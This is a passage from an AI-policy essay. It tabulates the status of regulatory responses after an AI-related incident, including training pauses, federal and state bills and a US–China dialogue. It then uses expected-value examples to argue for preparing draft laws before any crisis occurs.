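|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | Ended; new security controls in operation |
| White House accord | Apparently not | Adopted; first deadlines still ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, through an earlier draft | Formal proposal, under revision |
| Senate draft | Unclear | Under negotiation |
| Utah bill | Yes | Died before adoption |
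| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Yes | Replaced by a weaker law |
| Connecticut law | Yes | Adopted |
| US–China dialogue | Partly | Agreed; unclear whether the incident channel works |

The binding laws in the table that passed had all been started before the attack, and the measures governments adopted after it are voluntary or unwritten. Five months is too short for this to count as failure, since even the quickest treaty in the earlier comparison, on nuclear accidents, took effect six months after the disaster. None of these measures can pass a ten-year test before 2036.

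### Acting on a low estimate

Even a 10% chance of lasting reform can be reason enough to work towards it. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how much it changes that chance, how valuable the reform would be, and how many resources the work requires.

Preparing a draft law can be a better investment when lasting reform is unlikely than when it is likely, if the draft raises the chance of reform by more. Suppose a good draft costs $5 million to prepare and a lasting reform would prevent $1 billion of harm. If the draft raises the chance of reform from 10% to 12%, it is worth $20 million on average, four times its cost. If reform were already 80% likely and the draft added only 0.2 percentage points, it would be worth $2 million, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

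The calculation also has to include harmful responses. If the same campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of a bad law that does $3 billion of damage, the expected loss is $30 million, which exceeds the gain. People who draw that lesson from Iraq have a reason to prepare better plans and consider who might misuse them, even if they think reform is unlikely.

Past base rates also depend on how well people had prepared. *If Anyone Builds It* and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* both expect little from an unprepared public and conclude that preparation should start before any disaster. A draft written in advance won't overcome opposition from a powerful government, but it can save months while people are paying attention. Obernolte and Trahan could introduce a bill in July partly because they had been working on one in June.

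A low estimate counts heavily against simply waiting for a crisis. Multiplying Lifland's 75% chance that a warning shot happens by the invented 10% chance that lasting reform follows gives 7.5%, before allowing for the possibility that the warning comes too late. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning the same law now would be nearly as promising, and nobody would have to get hurt first. If the campaign failed, its draft law would still be available after the next incident.
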